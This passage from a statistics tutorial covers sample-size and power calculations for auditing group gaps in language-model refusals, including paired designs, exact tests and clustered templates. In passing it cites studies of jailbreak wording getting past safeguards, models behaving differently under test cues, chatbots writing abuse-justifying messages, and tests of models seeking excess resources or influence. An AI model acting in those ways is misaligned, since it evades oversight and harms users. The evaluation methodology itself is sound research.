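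If an auditor cannot collect enough prompts, Hickey and colleagues suggest calculating the smallest gap that the available prompts can detect. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) measures refusals on the 100 harmful prompts in JailbreakBench, a public benchmark. If an auditor split 100 prompts equally between two groups, and one group's failure rate was 5%, the smallest detectable gap would be nearly 20 percentage points. Knowing this beforehand, the auditor could look for more prompts or limit the claims that the audit is meant to support. Before running any models, Alseelawi and Aljumaily (2026) published *Qistas*, a protocol for fairness tests of language models in Iraq, which reports the smallest effects that their matched-pair design could detect.

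### Tolerated gaps and unequal groups

The calculation so far takes a gap of zero as the null hypothesis. Singh and colleagues use a more general one, that the gap is no larger than a tolerated amount, which the auditor chooses and may set to zero. Rejecting it shows that the disparity exceeds that amount. Their formula also allows groups of different sizes. If *N* is the total number of prompts and *w* is the share that goes to group A, then

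*N* = ( *z*(1 − α/2) + *z*(1 − β) )² × [ *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*w* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/(1 − *w*) ] / (gap − tolerated gap)².

With groups of equal size and a tolerated gap of zero, the running example needs 1,057 prompts per group. That is two fewer than before because this formula uses each group's own rate throughout, while the earlier one uses the average of the two rates for the null hypothesis.

Allowing a tolerated gap greatly increases the number of prompts needed, because the audit has to detect the excess over the tolerance, which is smaller than the whole gap. If the true gap is 3 points, the audit needs 2,377 prompts per group to show that it is larger than 1 point, and about 9,500 per group to show that it is larger than 2 points. An auditor who wants to show that a developer has exceeded an agreed limit can therefore expect to need several times as many prompts as one who wants to show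 only that some gap exists.

The tutorial's hypothesis is one-sided, since only a gap in the expected direction counts against the model, but its formula uses the two-sided critical value of 1.96. This is stricter than necessary, because it makes the chance of a false alarm at most about 2.5% rather than the stated 5%. With the one-sided value of 1.645, the running example would need 832 prompts per group, about a fifth fewer. The smaller sample is justified only if the auditor named the disadvantaged group beforehand and would ignore a gap in the other direction, however large. Most auditors would want to report a gap in either direction, so 1.96 is usually the right choice when the tolerated gap is zero.

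Singh and colleagues also derive the split that minimises the total number of prompts, called *Neyman allocation*. Each group receives prompts in proportion to the standard deviation of its outcome, √(*p*(1 − *p*)). For rates of 5% and 8%, this means 930 prompts for group A and 1,158 for group B. The total is 2,088, about 1% fewer than the 2,114 needed with equal groups.

Unequal groups save more prompts when the ratio between the rates is large, but the penalty for favoring the wrong group is also larger. For failure rates of 0.04% and 0.20%, the best division uses about 12,800 prompts, 13% fewer than equal groups, but the auditor has to know in advance which group has the higher failure rate. An auditor who gave the larger share to the group with the lower failure rate would need about 21,600 prompts for the same power, 47% more than with equal groups. Equal groups are a sensible default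 unless earlier data clearly show which rate is higher.

Sometimes prompts for one group are harder to obtain, for example because few writers know the dialect. Extra prompts for the other group can make up for the shortage, but only to a point. With 800 prompts for group B, the running example needs about 2,100 for group A. With fewer than 642 for group B, no number of prompts for group A is enough, because the chance error in group B's rate alone is too large.

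Singh and colleagues used real data to audit a model that predicts whether Americans earn more than $50,000 a year. It predicted a high income for 44.0% of white people and 34.8% of Black people, and detecting that difference would take about 855 people in total. They also compared the share of actual high earners whom the model identified in each group. This gap was larger, at 11 points instead of 9, but detecting it would take 1,379 people, mainly because only the high earners in the sample count towards it.

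Failure rates have the same problem, because only harmful prompts count towards them. Suppose an auditor samples real conversations instead of writing prompts, and one in ten contains a harmful request. Comparing failure rates of 5% and 8% takes 1,059 harmful requests per group, so the auditor would need about 10,590 conversations per group.

### When the counts are small

The formula and the chi-squared test both rely on a normal approximation. A common rule is to trust that approximation only if every expected count in the 2 by 2 table is at least 5, which takes about 1,470 prompts per group at a refusal rate of 0.34%.

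The usual alternative is *Fisher's exact test*. It holds the total number of refusals fixed and calculates how likely each possible split between the two groups would be if their true refusal rates were equal. The P value is the total probability of all splits no more likely than the observed one. *Operating with Data*, a statistics guide for heart surgeons, recommends the test for small samples, low expected counts or an empty cell, and adds that it is never wrong for unpaired data.

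Fisher's exact test keeps the false-positive rate at or below 5%, but the actual rate is often much lower, which reduces the test's power. With 100 prompts per group and 5 refusals in group A, 13 refusals in group B give a P value of 0.048 by the chi-squared test and 0.081 by Fisher's. Group B would need 15 refusals for the gap to be significant by Fisher's test. If both true rates were 5%, the chi-squared test would give a false positive in about 4.4% of audits and Fisher's in about 2.1%. If the true rates were 5% and 8%, the chi-squared test would have 13% power and Fisher's about 8%. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* reports that an exact test for paired data behaves similarly, with false-positive rates often half the nominal level or lower, and that this leads to needlessly large samples.

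With small samples, the choice of test can change whether a difference is statistically significant. Choi, Blume and Dupont (2015), in *Elucidating the Foundations of Statistical Inference with 2 x 2 Tables*, applied several tests to one dataset, in which one treatment succeeded in 1 of 10 cases and another in 5 of 10. The P values ranged from 0.049 to 0.143. One reason is that counts are whole numbers. Two groups of 10 have 121 possible pairs of counts, but only 7 if the total is fixed at 6 successes. A test with so few possible results can rarely have a false-positive rate close to 5%, so the rate has to be set lower.

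Statisticians disagree about how much information is lost by fixing the total. Choi and colleagues find that the loss is often negligible and blame the small number of possible results. In *Conditional and Unconditional Tests (and Sample Size) Based on Multiple Comparisons*, Martín Andrés, Herranz Tejedor and Álvarez Hernández (2015) cite a loss of up to 26% and favour *unconditional* exact tests, which do not fix the total. One of these, Boschloo's test, is always at least as powerful as Fisher's but takes more computation. It is usually the better choice for an auditor with small counts and suitable software.

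A *continuity correction* adjusts the chi-squared test for the fact that counts change in whole steps while the normal curve is smooth. It reduces the difference between observed and expected counts by half a step, which brings the P value close to that of Fisher's test. The matching sample size is

corrected *n* = (*n*/4) × [ 1 + √( 1 + 4/(*n* × gap) ) ]².

The correction adds roughly 2 divided by the gap to each group, according to StatPages' *Proportion Difference Power / Sample Size Calculation*, an online calculator. The number per group rises from 1,059 to 1,125 (6%) in the running example, and from 7,349 to 8,553 (16%) for failure rates of 0.04% and 0.20%. In StatsDirect, a statistics package, the corrected number is meant for audits that will use either the corrected chi-squared test or Fisher's exact test. The correction can add more than is needed. In an example with three subgroups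 of patients, Martín Andrés and colleagues calculated a total of 50 participants without it and 68 with it, while an exact test needed 62.

Simulation avoids these approximations. The auditor has a computer draw thousands of pairs of refusal counts from the assumed rates and apply the planned test to each pair. The share of significant results estimates the power. With 10,000 repetitions, this estimate has a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points when the power is 80%. *evalci* offers both a formula based on the normal approximation and a simulation.

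For two independent groups, a computer can calculate a test's exact power by adding up the probabilities of all the pairs of failure counts that would give a significant result. With 7,349 prompts per group and failure rates of 0.04% and 0.20%, the power is about 84% for the chi-squared test and 78% for Fisher's, compared with 80% from the formula. The difference is modest even though one group has only 3 expected failures. The auditor should still choose the test before calculating the sample size, because a sample large enough for one test may be slightly too small for another.

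### What the calculation assumes

The numbers in this section hold only under four assumptions.

- The prompts are independent. Paraphrases of the same request tend to produce the same outcome, so 1,059 paraphrases contain less information than 1,059 unrelated prompts. Sending the same requests for both groups also breaks this assumption, but usually reduces the number needed.
- The auditor fixes the number of prompts in advance. Checking the results repeatedly and stopping at the first significant gap produces more than 5% false positives.
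- Every label is correct. If the judge mistakes some answers for refusals, or the reverse, the observed gap can differ from the true one however many prompts the auditor collects.
- The auditor makes only one comparison. With ten groups there are 45 possible pairs, and some may differ significantly by chance.

The first assumption can fail even when an audit looks large. *VISTA* (Liao, Deng and Ren, 2026) tested models that interpret images and found that Qwen2-VL refused 50.8% of queries about pictures of Asian people and 35.4% about pictures of Black people. If the queries were independent, 162 per group would be enough to detect a gap that wide with 80% power. *VISTA* collected 1,000 responses per group, but from only 100 combinations of image and question, each repeated ten times. If the model always gave the same outcome for the same combination, the repeats would add no information,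 and the power would be about 60% even if the 100 combinations were independent of one another.

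## Using the same prompts for every group

Most audits use one set of requests and change only the group in each. *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor* (2026), for example, compares refusals for 44 pairs of identities, such as White and Black. Each request produces a *matched pair* of responses, one for each group. The two samples are not independent, because a model that refuses a request for one group will often refuse it for the other.

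Using the same prompts for every group usually reduces the number an auditor needs. If the model treats the two groups differently on 6% of requests, about 521 requests, each sent once per group, are enough to detect the 3-point gap in the running example. With separate prompts for each group, the auditor would need 1,059 per group.

### The table of paired outcomes

Suppose the auditor sends each of 1,000 requests twice, once from a user in group A and once from a user in group B. The model refuses 50 of them for group A and 80 for group B.

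| | Refused for B | Answered for B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused for A | 35 | 15 | 50 |
| Answered for A | 45 | 905 | 950 |
| Total | 80 | 920 | 1,000 |

The 35 requests that the model refuses for both groups add equally to both refusal totals, and the 905 that it answers for both add to neither. The gap therefore comes from the other 60 requests, the *discordant pairs*, and equals (45 − 15) / 1,000 = 3 percentage points.

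*McNemar's test* uses only these 60 pairs. If the two refusal rates are equal, a discordant pair is as likely to be a refusal for group A as for group B, so the 60 pairs should split like 60 tosses of a fair coin. The documentation for SAS, a statistics package, describes the test in the same way, as a comparison of one proportion with 0.5. If *b* and *c* are the numbers of discordant pairs in each direction, the statistic is

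χ² = (*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*).

McNemar's statistic here is 30² / 60 = 15, above the critical value of 3.84, and the P value is about 0.0001. The ordinary chi-squared test on the same totals, 50 and 80 refusals out of 1,000, gives 7.4 and a P value of 0.007.

The 940 pairs that agree affect the size of the gap but give no information about whether it is zero. If the other pairs split 45 to 15, the gap is 3 percentage points in 1,000 pairs but would be 30 points in 100.

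Finding no discordant pairs can also reveal a fault in the experiment. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) describes a test of whether speech transcripts help a model answer questions about video clips. Out of 400 questions, the model got exactly the same ones right with and without transcripts. The software had found no transcripts for those clips and, without warning, had added nothing to the prompts. An auditor who finds no discordant pairs should check that the group's name or dialect reached the model.

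### The number of pairs

The calculation follows the same steps as for independent prompts. Score each pair +1 if the model refuses only group B, −1 if it refuses only group A, and 0 otherwise. The average score is the gap, δ. If *d* is the share of discordant pairs, or *discordance*, the variance of a single score is *d* − δ², which becomes *d* when there is no gap. Requiring 80% of the observed gaps to exceed the significance threshold gives the number of pairs:

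*n* = [ *z*(1 − α/2) × √*d* + *z*(1 − β) × √(*d* − δ²) ]² / δ².

Zarathu's *Calculate Sample Size Needed to Compare Paired Proportions*, an online calculator, uses this formula and credits it to a 1987 paper by R. J. Connor. According to SAS, the formula tends to slightly overstate the required sample size.

With a discordance of 6% and a gap of 3 points, the first term in the brackets is 1.96 × √0.06 = 0.480 and the second is 0.84 × √0.0591 = 0.205. Their sum squared is 0.469, and dividing by 0.03² gives 521 pairs. The auditor has to write 521 requests and collect 1,042 responses, compared with 2,118 requests and 2,118 responses for independent groups. The 95% interval for an observed gap of 3 points would be as narrow as with 2,118 separate prompts.

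The saving depends on the discordance, which the two refusal rates alone do not determine.

| Discordance | Pairs needed | Expected discordant pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 260 | 8 |
| 4% | 347 | 14 |
| 6% | 521 | 31 |
| 9% | 783 | 70 |
| 12.2% | 1,062 | 130 |

*Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study* gives the limits shown in the top and bottom rows. Discordance can't be smaller than the gap, and it is as low as 3% only if the model refuses every request from group B that it refuses from group A. If the two responses to a request are unrelated, the discordance is *p*₁ + *p*₂ − 2*p*₁*p*₂, or 12.2%. Pairing then doesn't reduce the sample size needed, but it still ensures that both groups have the same mix of requests.

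Some discordance is unrelated to the group. If a model refuses a borderline request on half of its runs, the two responses in a pair will disagree half the time even if the model ignores the user's identity. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of gender bias in emergency triage, cites evidence that a model's responses to the same prompt can vary even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness. This noise affects both groups equally, so it does not create a gap, but it makes a real one harder to detect. If it raised the discordance from 6% to 9%, the audit would need 783 pairs. The auditor can measure the noise by sending each prompt twice and counting how often the outcome changes.

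A small pilot estimates the share of discordant pairs as imprecisely as it estimates refusal rates. If 6 of 100 pilot pairs disagree, the 95% interval for the true share runs from about 3% to 12.5%, which covers every row of the table. One solution is to fix the number of discordant pairs in advance instead of the total number of pairs. In the running example, the auditor would keep testing until about 31 pairs disagreed, without looking at which group the model refused. If the rates are equal and the pairs are independent, each discordant pair is still equally likely to be a refusal for either group, so this rule, unlike stopping at the first significant gap, does not increase false positives.

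### A shortcut that halves the sample

Another way to plan the audit is to use ρ, the correlation between the two outcomes in a pair. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, writes the variance of a pair's score as

*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂) − 2ρ √( *p*₁(1 − *p*₁) *p*₂(1 − *p*₂) ).

This equals *d* − δ². In the running example, ρ is 0.52. Kotawala also compared every pair of five open models on four benchmarks, for a total of 40 comparisons. The formula for independent samples required a median of 2.15 times as many questions as the paired formula, close to the saving in the running example.

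Kotawala shows that multiplying the sample size from a calculator for independent groups by 1 − ρ can give half the sample required. An evaluation needs 1,028 pairs to detect a difference between rates of 65% and 60% when ρ is 0.3. Kotawala reports that three common tools and formulas, including G\*Power and the R package pwr, return 736, which multiplying by 1 − ρ reduces to 515.

The mistake is in the starting number. A sample of 736 is enough to compare one rate with a fixed value, but comparing two independent groups takes 1,471 per group because both rates contain chance error. Multiplying 1,471 by 0.7 gives 1,030, almost exactly the right answer, so the shortcut is safe only if the calculator allows for chance error in both groups. An auditor can check this by entering rates of 5% and 8%, which should return roughly 1,050 prompts per group, not 520. Starting from the smaller number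 would give an audit about 249 pairs instead of 521, and power of about 49% instead of 80%.

### Fewer than six discordant pairs

When there are few discordant pairs, the auditor can replace the normal approximation with exact coin-toss probabilities. If all *k* discordant pairs go the same way, the two-sided P value is 2 × (1/2)^*k*, which is 0.063 for five pairs and 0.031 for six. With fewer than six discordant pairs, the exact test cannot reach P < 0.05, however many pairs the auditor collected.

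*A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026) compares automated and human judges on small sets of audio clips. Some of its comparisons fell just short of this limit. All five discordant clips favoured the same judge, but the result was not significant.

The minimum of six discordant pairs also limits which gaps a small audit can detect. With 100 pairs, six discordant pairs in the same direction produce an observed gap of 6 points, and no smaller gap can be significant. If the model refused 5 of 100 requests for group A and 8 for group B, the exact P value would be at least 0.25 no matter how the refusals overlapped. If the true rates were 5% and 8%, with 6% discordance, about 44% of audits with 100 pairs would have fewer than six discordant pairs, and the power of the exact test would be about 10%.

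An auditor can sometimes see this problem before collecting any data. In *Consistency Is Not Correction*, Sethi (2026) studied methods that replace a language model's answer when the model seems unsure. In one test, the model had made only four errors on 60 arithmetic problems. Even a method that corrected all four and introduced no new errors would have produced only four discordant pairs, too few for a significant result. In a refusal audit, the number of discordant pairs cannot exceed the total number of refusals. If both groups' refusal rates are near Fable 5.1's 0.34%, an auditor needs about 880 pairs to expect even six refusals in total.

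Like Fisher's test, the exact test loses some power. In Kotawala's simulations with 500 pairs, its power was about 3 points lower than the ordinary McNemar test's. The *mid-p* test is a compromise that subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact P value. For five discordant pairs in one direction, this gives 0.031 instead of 0.063. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* reports that the mid-p test kept false positives below 5% in all 9,595 scenarios examined. To detect a 15-point gap with 80% power, the mid-p test needed an average of 104 pairs and the exact test needed 113.

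The ordinary version of McNemar's test is too lenient when the counts are this small. If there are four discordant pairs and all four go the same way, the result is significant (P = 0.046), even though four coin tosses all land the same way one time in eight.

### Large gaps and small ones

A hundred pairs can be more than enough to detect a large gap. In *SomaliBench Eval*, Dahir (2026) gave four small open models the same 100 harmful requests in English and Somali. Dahir, a native Somali speaker, had checked the translations.

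| Model | Refused in English | Refused in Somali | Gap (points) | Refused only in English | Refused only in Somali |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100 | 7 | 93 | 93 | 0 |
| Aya 23 8B | 83 | 5 | 78 | 82 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 96 | 25 | 71 | 73 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 100 | 60 | 40 | 40 | 0 |

Every exact P value is below one in a hundred billion, although most of the Somali responses that replaced refusals were unclear or off-topic, not harmful. Gemma had the smallest gap, but all 40 of its discordant pairs differed in the same direction. If the true gap were that size and no pairs were discordant in the other direction, 19 pairs would give 80% power.

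The same 100 pairs would miss most small gaps. Even if every discordant pair differed in the same direction, the smallest gap detectable with 80% power would be about 8 points. Dahir notes that the benchmark is large enough to detect only big differences between languages and treats the results for individual topics as rough indications. Two topics, privacy and self-harm, have 10 pairs each, so only an observed gap of at least 60 points could be significant by the exact test.

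Dahir plans to expand the benchmark to about 500 pairs. That would give nearly 80% power to detect a 3-point gap if 6% of pairs were discordant. But translating a prompt may produce more discordant pairs than changing a name, and if 20% were discordant, the smallest detectable gap would be 5.6 points.

For their Iraqi protocol, Alseelawi and Aljumaily designed pairs of legitimate requests that differ only in the community mentioned. They had planned 30 pairs for the refusal test, but they assumed that 30% of pairs would be discordant, which would give only nine. With nine discordant pairs, the test would reach 80% power only if 91% of them went the same way, so they raised the number of pairs to 50.

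The table shows what 50 pairs can detect for different numbers of discordant pairs. The last column converts each split into a gap.

| Discordant pairs out of 50 | Least one-sided split detectable | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 96:4 | 11 |
| 9 | 91:9 | 15 |
| 15 | 84:16 | 20 |
| 25 | 77:23 | 27 |

At the assumed discordance of 30%, 50 pairs can therefore detect a gap of about 20 points. Alseelawi and Aljumaily calculate that detecting a 75:25 split takes about 30 discordant pairs, or 60% of the planned set. The running example has the same split, but its discordance is only 6%, so 50 pairs would yield three discordant pairs on average. Only about 8% of such audits would yield six or more discordant pairs.

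Their protocol also shows how hard it is to write prompts that differ in only one way. When Alseelawi reviewed the first 25 groups of matched prompts, 24 needed correction. In some groups, changing the Iraqi province also meant switching between Arab and Kurdish regions, so a difference in refusals could have been due to region or ethnicity.

Another way to get more discordant pairs is to choose borderline requests. In *The Domestic Unprotected Zone*, Lyu, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch (2026) asked chatbots to write messages justifying digital abuse. They gave each chatbot 300 matched pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair described the victim as an intimate partner, such as "my wife", and the other as a stranger or acquaintance. They favoured scenarios in which the chatbots had already failed to refuse. Describing the victim as an intimate partner multiplied failures by 4.4 for ChatGPT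 5.2 and by 10.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Selecting requests this way can save many prompts. If the auditor in the running example used requests with 30% discordance and the same 75:25 split, the gap would be 15 points and 103 pairs would be enough. But the larger gap would apply only to the selected requests. Lyu and colleagues make the same distinction and report overall failure rates from a separate, balanced set of prompts. They argue that the selection does not bias the paired comparison, which holds if the label makes no difference to any request. If the label raises failures in some scenarios and lowers them in others, the result also depends on which scenarios the auditor selects.

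### Ignoring the pairing

Many audits collect matched pairs but analyse them as independent samples. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), which compares prompts for classifying documents, calls an unpaired test on shared items "both invalid and less powerful". The test is invalid because its standard error is wrong. When the outcomes in each pair are positively correlated, the standard error is too large, so the usual error is to miss a real gap rather than report a false one.

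If both groups have a refusal rate of 5% and the correlation is 0.5, the ordinary chi-squared test would give a false positive in about 0.6% of audits instead of 5%. With the running example's 521 pairs, it would detect the gap only about half the time, and would need 876 pairs to reach 80% power. The intervals that Haq and Saldías report for stated identities and dialects are probably too wide for the same reason.

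This affects how to read a non-significant result in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*. For that paper, Khorramrouz and Levy inserted 41 groups into 800 templates for harmful requests, making 32,800 prompts. They ran each prompt once on each model and used chi-squared tests to compare the groups' rates of refusal, partial refusal and compliance.

Fifteen of the 16 combinations of model setting and attribute (gender, religion, nationality or sexual orientation) showed significant differences. Ignoring a positive correlation between versions of the same template would have made such differences harder to detect, so it does not cast doubt on these results. Khorramrouz and Levy describe the remaining combination, gender in GPT-4o, as showing no refusal bias. They report a P value of 0.087 in the main text and 0.209 in the appendix. Neither value shows parity, which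 would require a paired equivalence test.

A paired analysis could have been more sensitive. The appendix lists 3,220 prompts from templates that GPT-4o refused for all five genders, which implies 644 templates. At most 156 of the 800 templates could therefore have had refusal outcomes that differed by gender. If GPT-4o refused about 85% of prompts for each gender, at most 9% of templates could have had different outcomes for any two genders. McNemar's test could then detect a gap of about 3 percentage points, compared with about 4.4 for a test that ignored the pairing.

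*Cochran's Q* extends McNemar's test to more than two versions of the same prompt, such as the five gender versions here. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) uses it to compare refusals across five cues about whether a model is being tested or deployed, and McNemar's test to compare two cues. Khorramrouz and Levy used a test for repeated measurements, Friedman's test, to compare the lengths of refusals, but did not use one to compare refusal rates.

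Pairing sometimes increases the standard error instead of reducing it. Aya refused five of Dahir's requests in Somali, and four of those were among the 17 it had not refused in English. The outcomes were negatively correlated, so the correct standard error for the gap is 5.0 points, while the formula for independent samples gives 4.3. An unpaired test would have overstated the precision, although the conclusion would have been the same with a gap of 78 points. McNemar's test handles correlation in either direction, but it assumes that the pairs are independent of one another, which is false if many of the requests are paraphrases of the same template.

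## Paraphrases, templates and repeated samples that fail together

To get the 521 matched pairs in the running example, an auditor might write about 50 requests and generate ten variants of each. But if the model refuses one variant for group B only, it is more likely to do the same with the other nine, so each variant adds less information than a new request would. If the correlation between variants of the same request is 0.2, the audit needs about 1,459 pairs instead of 521.

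### How one weakness produces many failures

A *cluster* is a set of prompts or responses with a common origin, such as paraphrases of one template, translations of one question or repeated answers to one prompt. Suppose a model tends to refuse prompts containing the word "overdose". It might refuse all 20 paraphrases of a question about first aid for an overdose, and the auditor would count 20 refusals with a single cause.

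Paraphrases do not always fail together. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) builds clusters of harmless paraphrases from three public benchmarks to study models that accept one phrasing and refuse another that means nearly the same thing. The auditor therefore has to measure how closely the outcomes in a cluster agree.

Different requests can also form a cluster because they share some wording. Safety testers often put the same attack wording around hundreds of harmful requests, and if that wording gets past the model's safeguards once, it will probably do so many times.

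*A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) shows how much a shared wording can affect a measured rate. The experiment measured how often models abandoned an answer when a user pushed back, using five wordings for each type of pushback. One wording produced apparent abandonment in 0.9% of cases and three others in 25% to 30%. Those three omitted an explicit request to reconsider, and the models often objected to the premise instead. For example, when told that their friends disagreed, some replied that they had no friends. An auditor who used only the wording with the 0.9% result would have measured a rate near 1% however many questions the test contained.

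The single Singlish instruction that Haq and Saldías used has the same weakness, because it was part of all 2,201 Singlish prompts.

Some clusters are harder to spot because the prompts share no template. Alseelawi and Aljumaily found on review that their first three pairs of refusal prompts all concerned an outsider asking about a community's internal disputes. A model that was cautious about that one subject could have refused all of them.

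### Intraclass correlation and the design effect

The *intraclass correlation*, *r*, measures how alike the outcomes within a cluster are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). If the overall refusal rate is *p* and the model has refused one prompt in a cluster, the probability that it refuses another prompt from the same cluster is *p* + *r*(1 − *p*). With a refusal rate of 5% and *r* = 0.3, that probability is 33.5%.

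The effect on the sample size follows from adding up variances. A single outcome has variance *p*(1 − *p*). The total number of refusals in a cluster of *m* prompts has *m* of these variances, plus a covariance of *rp*(1 − *p*) for each of the *m*(*m* − 1) ordered pairs of prompts. The variance of the total is therefore

*mp*(1 − *p*) × [ 1 + (*m* − 1)*r* ].

The term in square brackets is the *design effect*, the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent prompts that would be equally informative.

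Suppose an auditor writes 50 templates with 20 paraphrases each, and *r*, the correlation between results from the same template, is 0.3. The design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7, so the 1,000 prompts give about as much precision as 149 independent ones. For a refusal rate of 5%, the standard error is 1.8 percentage points, compared with 0.7 if all 1,000 prompts were independent.

Adding more paraphrases of the same 50 templates would barely increase the effective sample size. With 100 paraphrases per template, the 5,000 prompts would be equivalent to 163 independent ones. Because results within a template have a correlation of 0.3, no number of paraphrases could raise the effective sample size above 50/0.3, or about 167. Doubling the number of templates would double the effective sample size.

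Even a small correlation within clusters can greatly reduce the effective sample size when the clusters are large. Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that clusters of 25 prompts with *r* = 0.1 have a design effect of 3.4, which makes the effective sample size 29% of the nominal one. Alseelawi and Aljumaily plan for only two pairs per template in one of their tests, so a correlation of 0.3 gives a design effect of 1.3.

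In the running example, with ten variants per template and a correlation of 0.2 between their paired differences, the design effect is 2.8. This raises the requirement from 521 to about 1,459. The table shows how the requirement changes with the number of variants.

| Variants per template | Pairs needed | Templates needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 521 | 521 |
| 2 | 625 | 313 |
| 5 | 938 | 188 |
| 10 | 1,459 | 146 |
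| 20 | 2,501 | 126 |

Using more variants per template reduces the number of templates to write but increases the number of responses to collect and label. Going from 10 variants per template to 20 saves only 20 templates and adds more than 1,000 pairs. The evaluation needs at least 105 templates, however many variants each one has.

If the auditor ignored the clustering and collected 521 pairs from about 52 templates, the effective sample would be 186 pairs. A test that allowed for the clustering would have about 39% power. The ordinary McNemar test would reject more often, but only because its standard error is too small. If there were no true gap, it would falsely detect one in about 24% of audits instead of 5%.

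### Separate templates and shared templates

Clustering is most harmful when each group has its own templates. If group B's templates happen to be more sensitive, group B will have a higher refusal rate, and adding paraphrases of the same templates will not correct this. When both groups share every template, a sensitive template raises both refusal rates, so its effect on the gap cancels out. The remaining problem is *template-by-group variation*, meaning that the size of the gap differs between templates.

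To compare the two designs, let *V* be the variance of a single outcome, and suppose there are *k* templates with *m* variants each. A share *a* of the variance comes from template difficulty that affects both groups equally, and a share *b* comes from template-by-group variation. The intraclass correlation of the refusals is then *a* + *b*. The variance of the gap is

separate templates: 2*V* × [ (*a* + *b*)/*k* + (1 − *a* − *b*)/(*km*) ]

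shared templates: 2*V* × [ *b*/*k* + (1 − *a* − *b*)/(*km*) ].

The only difference is that *a*/*k* disappears when the groups share templates. The table applies these formulas to refusal rates of 5% and 8%, with 1,000 prompts per group and an intraclass correlation of 0.3.

| Design | Standard error of the gap (points) | Power to detect 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 unrelated prompts per group | 1.1 | 78% |
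| 50 separate templates per group, 20 variants each | 2.8 | 18% |
| 50 shared templates, *a* = 0.25 and *b* = 0.05 | 1.4 | 55% |
| 50 shared templates, *a* = 0.3 and *b* = 0 | 0.9 | 90% |

With no template-by-group variation, 50 shared templates estimate the gap more precisely than 1,000 unrelated prompts per group, for the same reason that matched pairs do. But even a little template-by-group variation removes that advantage.

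An auditor planning a matched audit should therefore use the correlation between paired differences, not the correlation between refusals. In the third row of the table, refusals have a correlation of 0.3 and a design effect of 6.7, but paired differences have a correlation of only 0.07 and a design effect of 2.3. Using the design effect of 6.7 would make the audit nearly three times as large as necessary.

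Khorramrouz and Levy used the same templates for every group, so differences in how sensitive the templates were largely cancel out when groups are compared. ToxiGen has separate statements about each group. If many of its statements about one group are variations on the same theme, none of the clustering's effect cancels out when that group is compared with others.

### Clustered standard errors

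Once the data are in, an auditor can calculate a standard error that allows for clustering without estimating *r* first. Miller gives a version for matched comparisons, which an auditor can apply to the pair scores of +1, −1 and 0 from the previous section. With *n* pairs in total, the clustered standard error is

(1/*n*) × √( sum over templates of [ sum over the template's pairs of (score − average score) ]² ).

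Because the deviations within a template are added up before squaring, deviations in the same direction accumulate and make the standard error larger. Unrelated deviations tend to cancel, which leaves the result close to the ordinary standard error.

In 1,000 pairs from the previous section, the model refused 45 for group B only and 15 for group A only, and McNemar's test gave a P value of about 0.0001. Suppose those pairs came from 100 templates with ten variants each, and in three of those templates the model refused all ten variants for group B only. The other 30 discordant pairs, 15 in each direction, came from 30 different templates.

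The gap is still 3 percentage points, but the three templates account for all of it. Each adds (10 − 0.3)², or 94, to the sum over templates, and the other 97 templates add 39 in total. The clustered standard error is √321/1,000, or 1.8 points, compared with 0.8 points if the auditor ignores the templates. The 95% interval is −0.5 to +6.5 points, so the gap is no longer significant.

Miller compared clustered and ordinary standard errors for Anthropic models on three public benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H ask several questions about each passage, and MGSM contains translations of the same mathematics problems. The last column is the number of questions divided by the square of the inflation.

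| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Inflation of the standard error | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 times | about 1,030 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 times | about 2,890 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 times | about 710 |

DROP has almost three times as many questions as RACE-H but gives about a third as much independent information. If the clusters within each benchmark were equal in size, the intraclass correlations would be about 0.54 for DROP, 0.09 for RACE-H and 0.28 for MGSM. These correlations are for correct answers, and those for refusals may be higher or lower, but the differences between benchmarks show that an auditor cannot assume one standard value of *r*.

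The MGSM figure applies to a model's average score over all languages. Using translations of the same problems would help in comparing two languages, because a hard problem is hard in both.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) applied the same principle to changes in a model's behaviour after retraining. One test had 30 questions about whether a model would seek more resources or influence than it needed, with six paraphrases of each. Kaplan treated the 30 questions, not the 180 paraphrases, as the independent units. The smallest change the test could detect was about 3 percentage points for a model that gave the desired answer about 95% of the time, and 6.5 to 11 points for models with more variable answers. Detecting a 5-point change in those models would have taken 50 to 140 questions.

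### Repeated answers to the same prompt

Repeated answers to one prompt also form a cluster. Miller separates the variance of an evaluation score into a part that comes from the choice of prompts and a part that comes from randomness in the model's answers. With *n* prompts and *K* answers to each,

variance = ( variance between prompts + random variance / *K* ) / *n*.

Repeated samples reduce only the variance that comes from randomness in the model's answers. In Miller's example, the probability of a correct answer is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. Compared with one answer per question, two reduce the total variance by a third and four reduce it by half, but no number of repeats can reduce it by more than two thirds.

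Refusals are often more consistent than that. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) collected 20 responses per prompt from Llama 3.1 8B under different random seeds and temperatures. A single response matched the majority outcome for 92.5% of prompts, and the majority of three responses matched it for 95%. If repeated outcomes had a correlation of 0.8, three answers to each of 500 prompts would give as much information as one answer to each of 577 independent prompts. Ten answers to each would be equivalent to 610 prompts, so collecting ten times as many responses would increase the effective sample size by 22%.

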